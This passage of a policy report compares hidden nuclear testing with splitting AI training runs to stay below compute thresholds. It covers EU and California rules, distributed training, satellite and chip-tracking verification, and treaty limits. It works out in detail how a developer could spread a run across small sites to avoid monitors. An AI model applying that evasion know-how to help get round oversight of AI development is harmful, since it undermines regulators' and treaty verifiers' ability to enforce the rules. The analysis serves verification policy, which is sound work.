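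The Academy's panel accepted that Russia could fully develop light battlefield weapons of up to 1 or 2 kt if it evaded detection. The Council accepted that Russia could use low-yield evasive tests to modernise its stockpile or develop new tactical weapons, and that such weapons could threaten American allies on Russia's borders. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told NPR that China might want lower-yield weapons for a limited war with the United States, or new warheads for hypersonic missiles. The Soviet Union's long use of hydronuclear experiments suggests that its designers found them worthwhile.

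Yeaw also argued that states do not run such risks without expecting significant gain. This is weak evidence because it assumes that the tests happened, and even if they did, it does not show whether the designers were right about the gain. The sceptics' better evidence is the panels' admission that small tests can produce usable small weapons. That admission does not depend on any disputed event.

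### The case that they do not alter the balance

The Academy's panel concluded that states able to hide small tests already have weapons as good as those they could develop with such tests. Russia could convert an existing low-yield weapon to an even lower yield, and the Council thought it could almost certainly field new tactical weapons from past designs without testing. To develop a new strategic warhead outside its test experience, a state would need several tests of more than 1 kt, which American monitoring would probably detect even if the state tried to muffle them.

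France's experience is some evidence that past tests can replace new ones. In the 2000s, it planned a replacement warhead for its cruise missiles based on a concept it had validated in its final test series, in 1995.

The panel also addressed the fear that cheating would give Russia or China a more reliable stockpile. This would hurt the United States only if American weapons became unreliable without testing, and the panel judged that they would not. Later experience supports that judgement. After more than a decade of maintaining weapons through simulation and non-nuclear experiments, the heads of the American laboratories told the Council that hydronuclear tests were not among their highest priorities, and that even if they were allowed to run them, they would rather spend the money on modelling.

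These conclusions rest on the judgement of people with access to American test data, and outsiders cannot check most of it. They also cover only whether hidden tests would threaten the United States or force it to test again. A new 500-ton weapon might matter a good deal to one of Russia's neighbours even if it changed little for the United States.

In 2002 the panel described a Chinese force of about 20 intercontinental missiles and saw little reason for China to want different warheads. China now has about 600 warheads and, according to the Pentagon, aims for 1,000 by 2030. It probably has more incentive now to make warheads that are smaller or use less plutonium. However, the panel predicted that China could expand its force greatly with warhead types it had already tested, and the growth so far does not contradict that. The argument that small tests cannot validate a new strategic warhead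 does not depend on the size of the arsenal.

### "On an equal basis"

In October 2025, President Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing "on an equal basis." According to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets, he said he did not want the United States to be the only country that did not test, and he named Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan as countries that did. The White House did not specify which kind of test he meant, or whether it would involve setting off a warhead.

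The ambiguity matters because the accusations concern small tests. If equality means matching alleged Russian hydronuclear experiments, the United States would be resuming something its own laboratories ranked low. If it means full-scale tests, it would go well beyond anything the United States accuses Russia or China of doing. According to experts cited in *Experts* (Losey, 2025), other countries would follow a return to full-scale tests and use the chance to catch up.

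DiNanno's speech the following February suggested that the alleged Chinese tests had motivated the president's order. In October 2026 Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, argued that a return to testing would be a strategic disaster even if China had tested in 2020. At that point he still described American tests as only threatened.

The administration has also treated the problem as one of detection. After the Nevada cavity experiment of September 2026, Brandon Williams, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, said "You cannot evade American innovation", according to KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts*. Better detection of muffled explosions would help with tests with yields of hundreds of tons, but not with hydronuclear tests.

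For the smallest tests, Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at one another's test sites. His association and others first proposed this in 2005, when some states dismissed it as premature. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw has said China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as those the United States accepts near its Nevada site.

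## AI training: what is known about splitting a run below a monitoring threshold

No treaty limits the training of AI models, and no remote network comparable to the IMS monitors it. The European Union, California and some other jurisdictions have set compute thresholds, which impose extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed a given amount of computation. The EU and Californian rules rely on developers to declare what they train. Researchers have worked out how states might check compliance with a stricter agreement. Much of that work assumes that a very large training run needs a very large building full of chips. Distributed training, which uses chips in several places to train one model, weakens that assumption.

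### How a training run works and how its computation is counted

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers start with random values and improve them by feeding the model text. Chips process a batch of text and calculate how to change each parameter so that the model would predict that text better. Because each chip processes only part of the batch, the chips share their results before applying the change and starting the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips exchange updates several times a second, which is why developers have traditionally kept them in one data centre.

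The unit of computation is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. For every token, a word or piece of a word, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. This gives the standard formula

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for them N counts only that fraction.

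A developer can also calculate a run's total operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of their capacity that goes into useful work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include both approaches. The hardware method needs care because a chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones.

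The Commission chose computation as its measure because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure that developers can easily estimate, but it calls that figure an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would match one that had needed 9 × 10²⁶ two years earlier, and models below a fixed threshold would become steadily more capable.

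### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. It must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below it to the category. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP is one factor in whether a model counts as general-purpose.

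California's threshold is ten times the EU's. Its frontier-model law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers anyone who has trained or begun training such a model, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Only these larger developers have to write a safety framework, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The US federal government also had a reporting rule at 10²⁶ FLOP, but only from October 2023 to January 2025.

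The EU and Californian laws put duties on developers who identify themselves, but neither creates a way to find an undeclared run. The EU's duties apply only to companies that place a model on the EU market, which includes using it internally to provide services there. They would not cover a government elsewhere that trained a model for its own use.

Proposals for international limits go much further. In 2025 a group led by Aaron Scher proposed an agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor it from 10²² FLOP, and require registration of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. No government has adopted it. The training thresholds apply to the total computation used to train a model, while the cluster threshold applies to the amount of hardware in one place.

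### What an outside observer could see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. Five need no permission from the suspected state, so they count as national technical means. The others need inspectors on the ground or chips with special features.

| Source of evidence | What it could reveal | What it leaves open |
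|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, visible and infrared | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heat from many chips | What the chips are computing |
| Data on electricity use | Roughly how much computation a site can perform | Small violations, and what the electricity is for |
| Customs records | Unusual imports of advanced chips | Chips made locally or bought earlier |
| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | Where the chips went and how their owner uses them |
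| Whistleblowers | The purpose of a site or a run | Anything that no insider reports |

These methods would work best against the largest sites. At the end of 2025, the biggest AI data centres held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers it impossible to hide a data centre on the scale used by the leading developers, because it would use too much electricity and take up too much space.

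Smaller sites are much harder to pick out. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and judge that too little to reveal a secret data centre. They cite one estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and another that more than 80 percent of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI. An analyst who noticed an unfamiliar 6-megawatt site would therefore have to rule out many innocent explanations. Detection also gets harder over time, because the computation chips perform per unit of electricity grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

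Satellites and electricity meters also cannot show which model a site is training, or whether it is training one at all. The same chips can run finished models for customers, which is called inference. Scher and Thiergart note that inference often keeps chips less busy than training does, and give 20 and 40 percent as example figures because companies do not publish real ones. Researchers have distinguished training from inference using measurements such as power draw, but nobody in those experiments was trying to mislead the classifier. Scher and Thiergart think the classifier would be more reliable if inspectors could first record known workloads on the monitored state's own machines, but this requires access and so is no longer remote monitoring.

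Several authors would therefore rather track chips than buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so a monitor could count the chips there. Inspectors could then visit declared data centres, check the inventory and install cameras. This could begin at once if states agreed. Chips that report their location would reduce the need for visits, but the chips already sold lack such features. Scher and Thiergart expect new designs with strong enough security to take two to five years to develop and spread. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) also bases its scheme on chips and inspections, not on distant sensors like those used to monitor the test ban.

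Counting chips also has an advantage over looking for buildings, because dividing 100,000 chips among many sites does not reduce the number that somebody has to make, sell and deliver. Distributed training is also less efficient than training in one place, so the same result takes more hardware. For this reason, Rahman ranks chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work among the most effective remedies. But a chip registry that starts today has to find the chips that manufacturers have already sold, and smuggling would leave gaps in it.

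A developer might also split a run across computers rented from several cloud companies to avoid oversight. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś and colleagues, 2025) calls this "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Each company would see only its own part of the run. Kryś and colleagues think monitors might detect the split from traffic between the parts, but only with difficulty unless the companies share information. In the United States, banks already report suspicious transactions to a central authority, and Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting that system to purchases of AI hardware.

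### Large sites joined by dedicated cables

Distributed training takes two forms that look very different to a monitor. In one, a company joins a few very large data centres with its own fibre-optic cables. Companies already do this on a modest scale. Google split the training of its Gemini 2.5 model across several neighbouring data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

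*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, works through an example run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times larger than the biggest known at the time. The run is spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States with a total power of 10 gigawatts. The sites process 1.1 billion tokens between updates, which takes just under 5 seconds. If they share their results in no more than a quarter of a second, training takes at most 5 percent longer, or 5 extra days in a 100-day run. Light takes 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km of cable, so most of the quarter-second is available for moving data. The cables and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

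The calculation assumes that engineers can keep 23 sites working together without frequent failures, which nobody has tried at this scale. Still, it gives strong reason to think that distance alone does not stop a wealthy company from training one model at many sites. Building this way would do little to help a developer avoid attention, because the smallest site in the example draws 300 megawatts, 50 times as much as the 5,000-chip site that Scher and Thiergart describe, and the cables would need permits in several states. Epoch AI expects companies to build this way because local grids cannot supply enough electricity in one place.

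### Small sites joined by the internet

The other form of distributed training uses small groups of chips connected by ordinary internet links, and the obstacle is that these links are slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the training time for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, if the sites shared every update in full over a household connection. Each of the roughly 235,000 updates would take about 8 days to send, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

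Researchers have reduced the traffic between sites mainly by letting each site work alone for longer. In the DiLoCo method, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before averaging its changes with those of the other sites. Douillard's team found only a small loss of quality with up to 500 steps between exchanges. Other methods compress the changes before the sites send them, or divide the model among the sites.

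Training copies of a model at separate sites is not equivalent to training in one place, because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of several good changes can be worse than any one of them. The loss of efficiency grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues as showing that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a centralised run to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and it goes far beyond the eight-site result it is based on.

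Actual training runs over the internet remain small. By the end of 2025, the largest had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest since then for which a figure is available is *Covenant-72B* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens using computers that anyone could contribute. The table compares two of these runs with two centralised ones.

| Model | How its developers trained it | Computation (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU threshold | Multiple of the California threshold |
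|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Large data centre | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Grok 4 | Large data centre | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 | 5 |

The Covenant team describes its run as the largest of its kind. That seems true by parameter count but perhaps not by computation, since Epoch AI's range for earlier runs extends slightly higher. The team also reports results comparable to centralised models of similar size. According to Rahman, the model matched Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, with substantially less training text. This is good evidence that slow links do not ruin a model at this scale, but weaker evidence that distributed training has no penalty, because training data and methods have improved since 2023.

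### Estimates of how far this could scale

In December 2025 Epoch AI judged that training runs conducted over the internet could technically reach the scale of the leading models, but that their organisers would probably not gather enough chips to do so this decade. The computation used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the leading models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

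To see whether the organisers could find the hardware, Epoch AI compared them with other large networks of independent computers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From this, Epoch AI concluded that runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that rapid growth might last another three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, runs would grow by a factor of 50 in 1.3 years and 5,000 in 2.8 years, so either growth would slow down or the hardware would run out sooner than Epoch AI suggests.

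Legal thresholds do not move with the frontier, so the comparison with the leading models matters less for regulation than it sounds. Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times more training compute to cross the EU threshold, which is roughly one year of growth at the past rate, and about 210 times more to cross California's. A distributed run could therefore pass a legal threshold years before it rivalled the best models. Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit regulators' reach if enforcement depends on large data centres.

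Projects that train models over the internet publish their methods and models, and have no reason to hide. Their progress is weak evidence of what a state with far more money could do, or of what it would lose by keeping the work secret. Epoch AI expects leading companies to avoid training over the internet as long as they can build efficient data centres, so a ban or a strict limit would be the main reason for a rich developer to choose it.

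Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for international limits on AI, modelled in 2026 how a developer could split a run across sites too small to need registration. He concluded that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold this way, though at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. His simulation takes its efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters. He extrapolates them to as many as 250 times more copies and to models 10 to 300 times larger, and he acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶ FLOP. He also assumes that the developer never runs short of good training text. His finding that the lower thresholds are within reach is better supported than his figures for the highest ones, since Covenant-72B has already come within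 a factor of about two of the proposed 10²⁴ limit.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI rules through hardware, calls the reliance on visible clusters "increasingly fragile" but repeats Kryś and colleagues' caution that nobody knows how well low-communication training can keep up with the leading models. It also reports the view of a critic named Mueller that AI computation is simply distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling computing in general. That view goes further than the evidence, because the most advanced chips still come from a handful of factories and every large run described here used specialised chips. Mueller's argument would be stronger if ordinary consumer hardware became good enough for large runs. Scher and Thiergart raise that possibility but don't predict it.

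Developers now spend more of their computation on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to a problem and learns from the ones that score well. This change may matter as much as faster links, because producing the answers takes most of the chip time and different computers can do it almost independently. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, used more than 800 contributing computers for this stage in 2025. Rahman treats the initial training on text as the hardest stage to distribute, so estimates that consider only that stage probably understate how much of a modern run could be spread across locations.

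### One hundred thousand chips at twenty sites

Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 100,000 H100s. If the run had to happen in one place, a monitor would only need to find data centres of that size, which are probably large enough to detect. If 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each could do the same work, the monitor would have to know about sites a twentieth of that size.

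They do not say how long such a run would take, but the calculation is short. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 40 percent of that is useful, 5,000 chips perform

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second,

or about 1.7 × 10²³ a day. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP at that rate takes about 580 days. Twenty sites working together need one-twentieth of the time, or about 29 days.

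| Threshold | One site of 5,000 H100s | 20 such sites, with no loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the proposed international limit | 6 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, European Union | 58 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, California | 580 days | 29 days |

The figures assume that the chips calculate with 16-bit numbers, that they run continuously without breakdowns, and that 20 sites do exactly 20 times the work of one. The 40 percent is only Scher and Thiergart's example. With the 30 percent that Epoch AI uses in its estimates, the figures in the last row become about 770 and 39 days.

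The most doubtful assumption is that splitting the run loses nothing. Scher and Thiergart suppose for the sake of argument that the split adds 30 percent to the cost, and think that a state bent on breaking an agreement would accept it. Extending the rule of a 1.5-fold loss for eight sites to 20 sites gives a factor of about 1.8, so the 20 sites would need 52 days instead of 29 to match a centralised run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With fast dedicated cables the loss would be much smaller. A legal threshold is based on the operations that the chips perform, not on how much the model gains from them. The run would therefore still cross 10²⁶ FLOP on day 29, but the model at that point would be about as good as one trained at a single site with 5.6 × 10²⁵.

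Nobody has published a run of this kind over ordinary internet links. Each contributor to Covenant-72B had eight chips, compared with 5,000 each in the example, and the whole run used about 1/200 of the example's computation. The 29-day figure is therefore a calculation based on the chips, not a forecast that such a run would succeed.

Splitting a run across sites lets a developer finish it sooner. Rahman uses a formula from work by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues to estimate the longest run worth doing. Beyond that length, a developer who waits can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. At recent rates of progress, the limit is about four and a half months. By that standard, a 580-day run at one site would be pointless, while a split run of 29 or even 52 days would be normal. If an international agreement slowed the whole field, a long run would make more sense, but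 it would also give inspectors and insiders more time to expose it.

The middle row of the table shows that a monitor cannot rely on the size of sites even when nobody splits a run, because a single site of 5,000 chips passes the EU threshold in about two months. To rule out a single site reaching 10²⁵ FLOP within a year, a monitor would have to track every site with more than about 800 H100s. For 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have to track every site with more than about 8,000. Once several sites can work on one model, no limit on site size is enough, and a monitor would have to watch the total number of chips that a state or company controls. Scher and Thiergart think the right size at which to begin monitoring could be 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100s, depending on how training methods develop.

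### Dividing a run in time

Splitting a run into stages is different from splitting it among sites. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, saves it, and later trains it twice more with the same amount each time. Each stage stays below California's 10²⁶ threshold, but the finished model has received 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule that applied to each stage separately would not cover it.

Counting a model's cumulative training computation closes this gap. The EU threshold applies to the cumulative computation used for training. California's total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the American law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In the example, the developer would cross the threshold during the third stage, after 2 × 10²⁵ of that stage's 4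 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When a developer derives a smaller model from a larger one, for instance by training it to imitate the larger one, the EU also counts the computation behind the larger model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The same rule covers a run split among sites, since the operations at all 20 sites go into one model. Legally, a developer therefore gains nothing by dividing the work in either case. When the stages belong to different companies, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation, so ordinary adaptation does not bring the full set of duties. The Commission says these guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the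 Act authoritatively.

Under cumulative counting, an honest developer knows what to add up and an inspector with access to the records has a figure to check, but the rule itself measures nothing. Satellite observations can show that a data centre ran at full power for three separate months, but not whether its chips trained one model or three, or served customers throughout.

To check a run's total compute without trusting the developer, a verifier would have to account for how the chips were used. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which data centres keep a register of their work and inspectors test samples of it, until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. At 40 percent use, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. At the end of 2025 the world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s, which provide about 138 billion chip-hours a year, so one such run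 would take up about a two-thousandth of a year's total. An agreement that used the EU's threshold would have to detect a tenth of that. Most of the chips belong to a few large companies whose sites are easy to find, so a verifier would not need such precision everywhere, but it would need a nearly complete count of the remaining chips.

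## How far the comparison between muffled tests and split training runs holds

In 2023 Baker compared verifying nuclear treaties with verifying possible rules on AI training. He covered treaties to stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons, treaties to limit American and Russian missiles, and test bans. He did not discuss muffled or very small tests. Comparisons below that cite no source are this report's own analysis.

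### Sensors or accounts

Baker draws lessons for AI less from the test ban than from the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. A test ban relies on distant sensors, whereas under the non-proliferation system states declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the accounts. Baker describes how states could keep similar accounts of AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), which proposes banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP, makes the same comparison.

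Baker points out that chips and nuclear material both have lawful uses, that companies as well as governments hold them, and that inspecting either could expose secrets. He also lists differences. Uranium centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can find, and he sees no obvious equivalent for AI. But only a handful of companies make advanced chips, while uranium comes from many places.

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of each nuclear verification system. For test bans, the closest case to an exception is a suspected explosion in 1979, for which the evidence is mixed. Baker wrote before the United States accused China of muffling tests, and he acknowledged that the public would not know about a failure that was kept secret.

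Earlier non-proliferation inspections concentrated on the sites that states had declared and missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq came close to making a weapon before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, part of which ran in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. A split training run would exploit the same gap by using unregistered sites, so in this respect it resembles Iraq's programme more than it resembles a muffled test.

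In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) identify the same weak point in AI enforcement. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden work, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computation, because every signal that could reveal a site weakens as the site shrinks.

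### Dividing the work

An explosion releases its energy all at once. A state cannot replace a 1 kt test with a hundred 10-ton tests, because its designers need to see how the device behaves at the higher yield. A training run, by contrast, depends on the total computation, minus whatever the splitting wastes, so the developer can spread it over many sites or stop for a month and resume from a saved copy.

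But each extra site is another that could be discovered. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of hiding one very large site. Splitting the run among 20 smaller sites improves the odds of hiding all of it only if each small site has a better than 89 percent chance of staying hidden, since 0.89 to the 20th power is about 0.1. This assumes that the chances are independent, which they would not be if one informant knew about all 20 sites. The same calculation applies to a state that carries out several hidden tests. However, identifying one nuclear explosion establishes a violation, while finding one of 20 training sites only gives inspectors a place to start.

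### The price of hiding

Muffling stops improving once the cavity is large enough. The largest measured reduction in signal from a nuclear explosion is a factor of about 70, in salt, and the National Research Council advised that a tester in hard rock could count on a factor of only 10 to 20. A test ten times larger needs a cavity with ten times the volume to be muffled equally well, and it still sends out a signal ten times stronger.

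No comparable ceiling limits how finely a developer can split a training run, but each further split wastes more compute. Under Epoch AI's rule, efficiency falls 1.5-fold for each eightfold increase in the number of sites. For a like-for-like comparison, shrinking each site by a factor of 70 would take about 200 sites, because the extra sites also have to make up for the lost efficiency. The run would need about 2.8 times as many chips as it would in one place. A run that needed 100,000 H100s at one site would need 280,000 across 200 sites, or about 1,400 at each.

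The rule comes from an experiment with eight sites, so the true penalty at 200 sites could be far from 2.8. The penalty could also fall, because engineers are still finding ways to train with less communication, whereas a salt cavity muffles an explosion no better today than it did in 1966.

### What remains visible

Both methods of hiding reduce one kind of evidence and increase another. To make a cavity in salt for a 1 kt test, the tester has to remove about 65,000 cubic metres of salt, usually as brine, and the amount of radioactive xenon still depends on the true yield. A developer who splits training across 200 small sites has to buy, deliver and power 280,000 chips instead of 100,000.

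Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. They cite a satellite-image classifier that recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A 10-megawatt site fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container.

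They warn that the 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis, and that a state might hide even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it could build the site underground, put it inside a power plant, or pump its heat into a large body of water. These methods resemble a decoupling cavity more closely than splitting a training run does, because they weaken the signal from a site without making the site smaller.

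The total number of chips is harder to disguise. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, so estimates that put the whole stock at 15.7 million may count only the traced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Because this limit is based on the total number of untraced chips, it also applies to a run split across many sites. The 200-site run would use more than a quarter of that million.

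Hidden chips are weaker evidence than xenon. Xenon can show that a nuclear explosion took place, while a secret stock of chips shows only that its owner could have trained a model. Monitors have weeks to catch a training run but only an instant to catch a test. Once the run ends, though, the chips can go back to ordinary work with no trace of the training unless they keep logs, whereas a test leaves a cavity and longer-lived debris in the ground.

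### A threshold that moves

The two cases differ most in how the target changes over time. Seismologists have improved their instruments while their target has stayed fairly stable. The Geneva network of 1958 was meant to detect tests of 5 kt, and today's network detects tests of 500 tons or less, while the tests most useful to a new nuclear state are still those above 1 kt. Monitors of AI training have a target that is getting harder to detect.

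Scher and Thiergart cite a gain of about threefold each year from better training methods, a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. Together with the 1.6-fold yearly gain in computation per unit of electricity, this would cut the power needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of 4.8 a year, or about 23 over two years. Splitting the run among 20 sites would cut the power each site needs only about 11-fold if Epoch AI's rule holds, because splitting loses efficiency.

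The threefold figure is a single estimate, now two years old. Scher and Thiergart think AI systems able to do AI research could speed up progress further. The table includes twofold and fivefold rates to show how much depends on the rate, but these are illustrations, not published estimates.

| Yearly gain from better training methods | Limit that would cover, in five years, what 10²⁶ FLOP covers now | Time for the power needed to fall tenfold |
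|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 24 months |
| Threefold | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 18 months |
| Fivefold | 3 × 10²² FLOP | 13 months |

After five years, the slowest and fastest rates of algorithmic progress give compute limits that differ by a factor of about 100, so negotiators could not sensibly write a schedule of cuts into a treaty. They would have to let some body revise the limit as evidence came in. Baker also argued that a compute threshold should change as algorithms improve. The 150 kt limit of 1974 never needed such revision.

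The problem is softened if a state can no longer buy new chips, because it would not benefit from their better efficiency and only the gains in training methods would continue. It is also softened because the same progress helps the developers with the most hardware. Scher and Thiergart note that watching the largest users of computation may be enough if governments worry only about the most capable models of the day, but it will not be enough if they worry about a fixed level of danger.

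### What a treaty can do about a blind spot

One answer is to set the limit at a level where monitoring works, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1974 with a limit of 150 kt. No cavity could have hidden a test above that size. But both sides could go on testing smaller weapons, and they argued about how large explosions were instead of whether they had happened. According to Baker, President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit before either side had ratified the treaty, and the two governments later resolved the matter.

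Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals for a fixed limit on AI training, one by Anthony Aguirre and three by groups led by Andrea Miotti, Ananthi Al Ramiah and Aaron Scher. The table also shows how many H100s one site would need to reach each limit in a year, if 40 percent of their capacity went into useful work.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | H100s needed at one site | Could satellites find the site? |
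|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre; Miotti's group | 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | Probably, unless its owner hides it |
| Al Ramiah's group | 10²⁵ FLOP | 790 | Probably not |
| Scher's group | 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | No |

A high enough limit closes the loophole for muffled tests, but not for split training. Only the highest limit on training would make a single site that broke it large enough for satellites to detect, and that limit would have allowed Grok 4, which took about half as much computation. Developers could get around even this limit by splitting a run across 20 sites, which would need about 7,000 H100s each after the loss of efficiency that Epoch AI's rule implies.

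The CTBT instead bans every nuclear explosion, including those too small for sensors to detect. Any confirmed nuclear explosion is therefore a violation, whatever its size. Supporters cite the two American panels' judgement that hidden tests would add little to existing threats, while critics complain that the ban binds only honest states.

This bargain looks worse for AI. The panels could use decades of testing to judge what can be learned from a small explosion, but nobody has a comparable record for training runs. A run of a given size also becomes more valuable each year. If monitors miss a run, the state gets a finished model that it can use and copy, rather than the data it would get from a missed test. A ban on all training would also stop much harmless work. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* lists some of the benefits at stake, such as training on private data without exposing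 it and keeping AI from concentrating power in a few hands.

Counting totals has no close counterpart in the test treaties, since small explosions do not add up to a large one. IAEA accounting of nuclear material comes closer. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, its estimate of what one bomb needs, but Baker notes that critics think as little as an eighth of its standard amounts could be enough. This threshold, too, may therefore be higher than the amount a skilled violator needs. For AI, the EU and Californian rules already count totals, but a violator would falsify the records they rely on.

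States could also limit the supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is still feasible because TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If monitors tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* also regards export controls as useful even if training spreads out. But limiting supply would also restrict services that people want, because they run on the same chips. Experts faced a milder version of this trade-off during the test-ban debates, when they considered limits on chemical blasts that would have made tests harder to hide but restricted lawful mining.

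Inspections would do most to close the gap, but they are also the measure states have resisted most. The Soviet Union refused them in the first missile treaties for fear of spying but accepted them in the late 1980s. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system that states can extend. Random checks would suit split training well because the chance of picking a chip from a forbidden run depends on how many chips the run uses, not on whether they are in one building or 200. By Baker's formula, if 100,000 of 20.2 million chips took part in a forbidden run, inspectors who picked about 460 chips at random would have a 90 percent chance of choosing at least one that took part.

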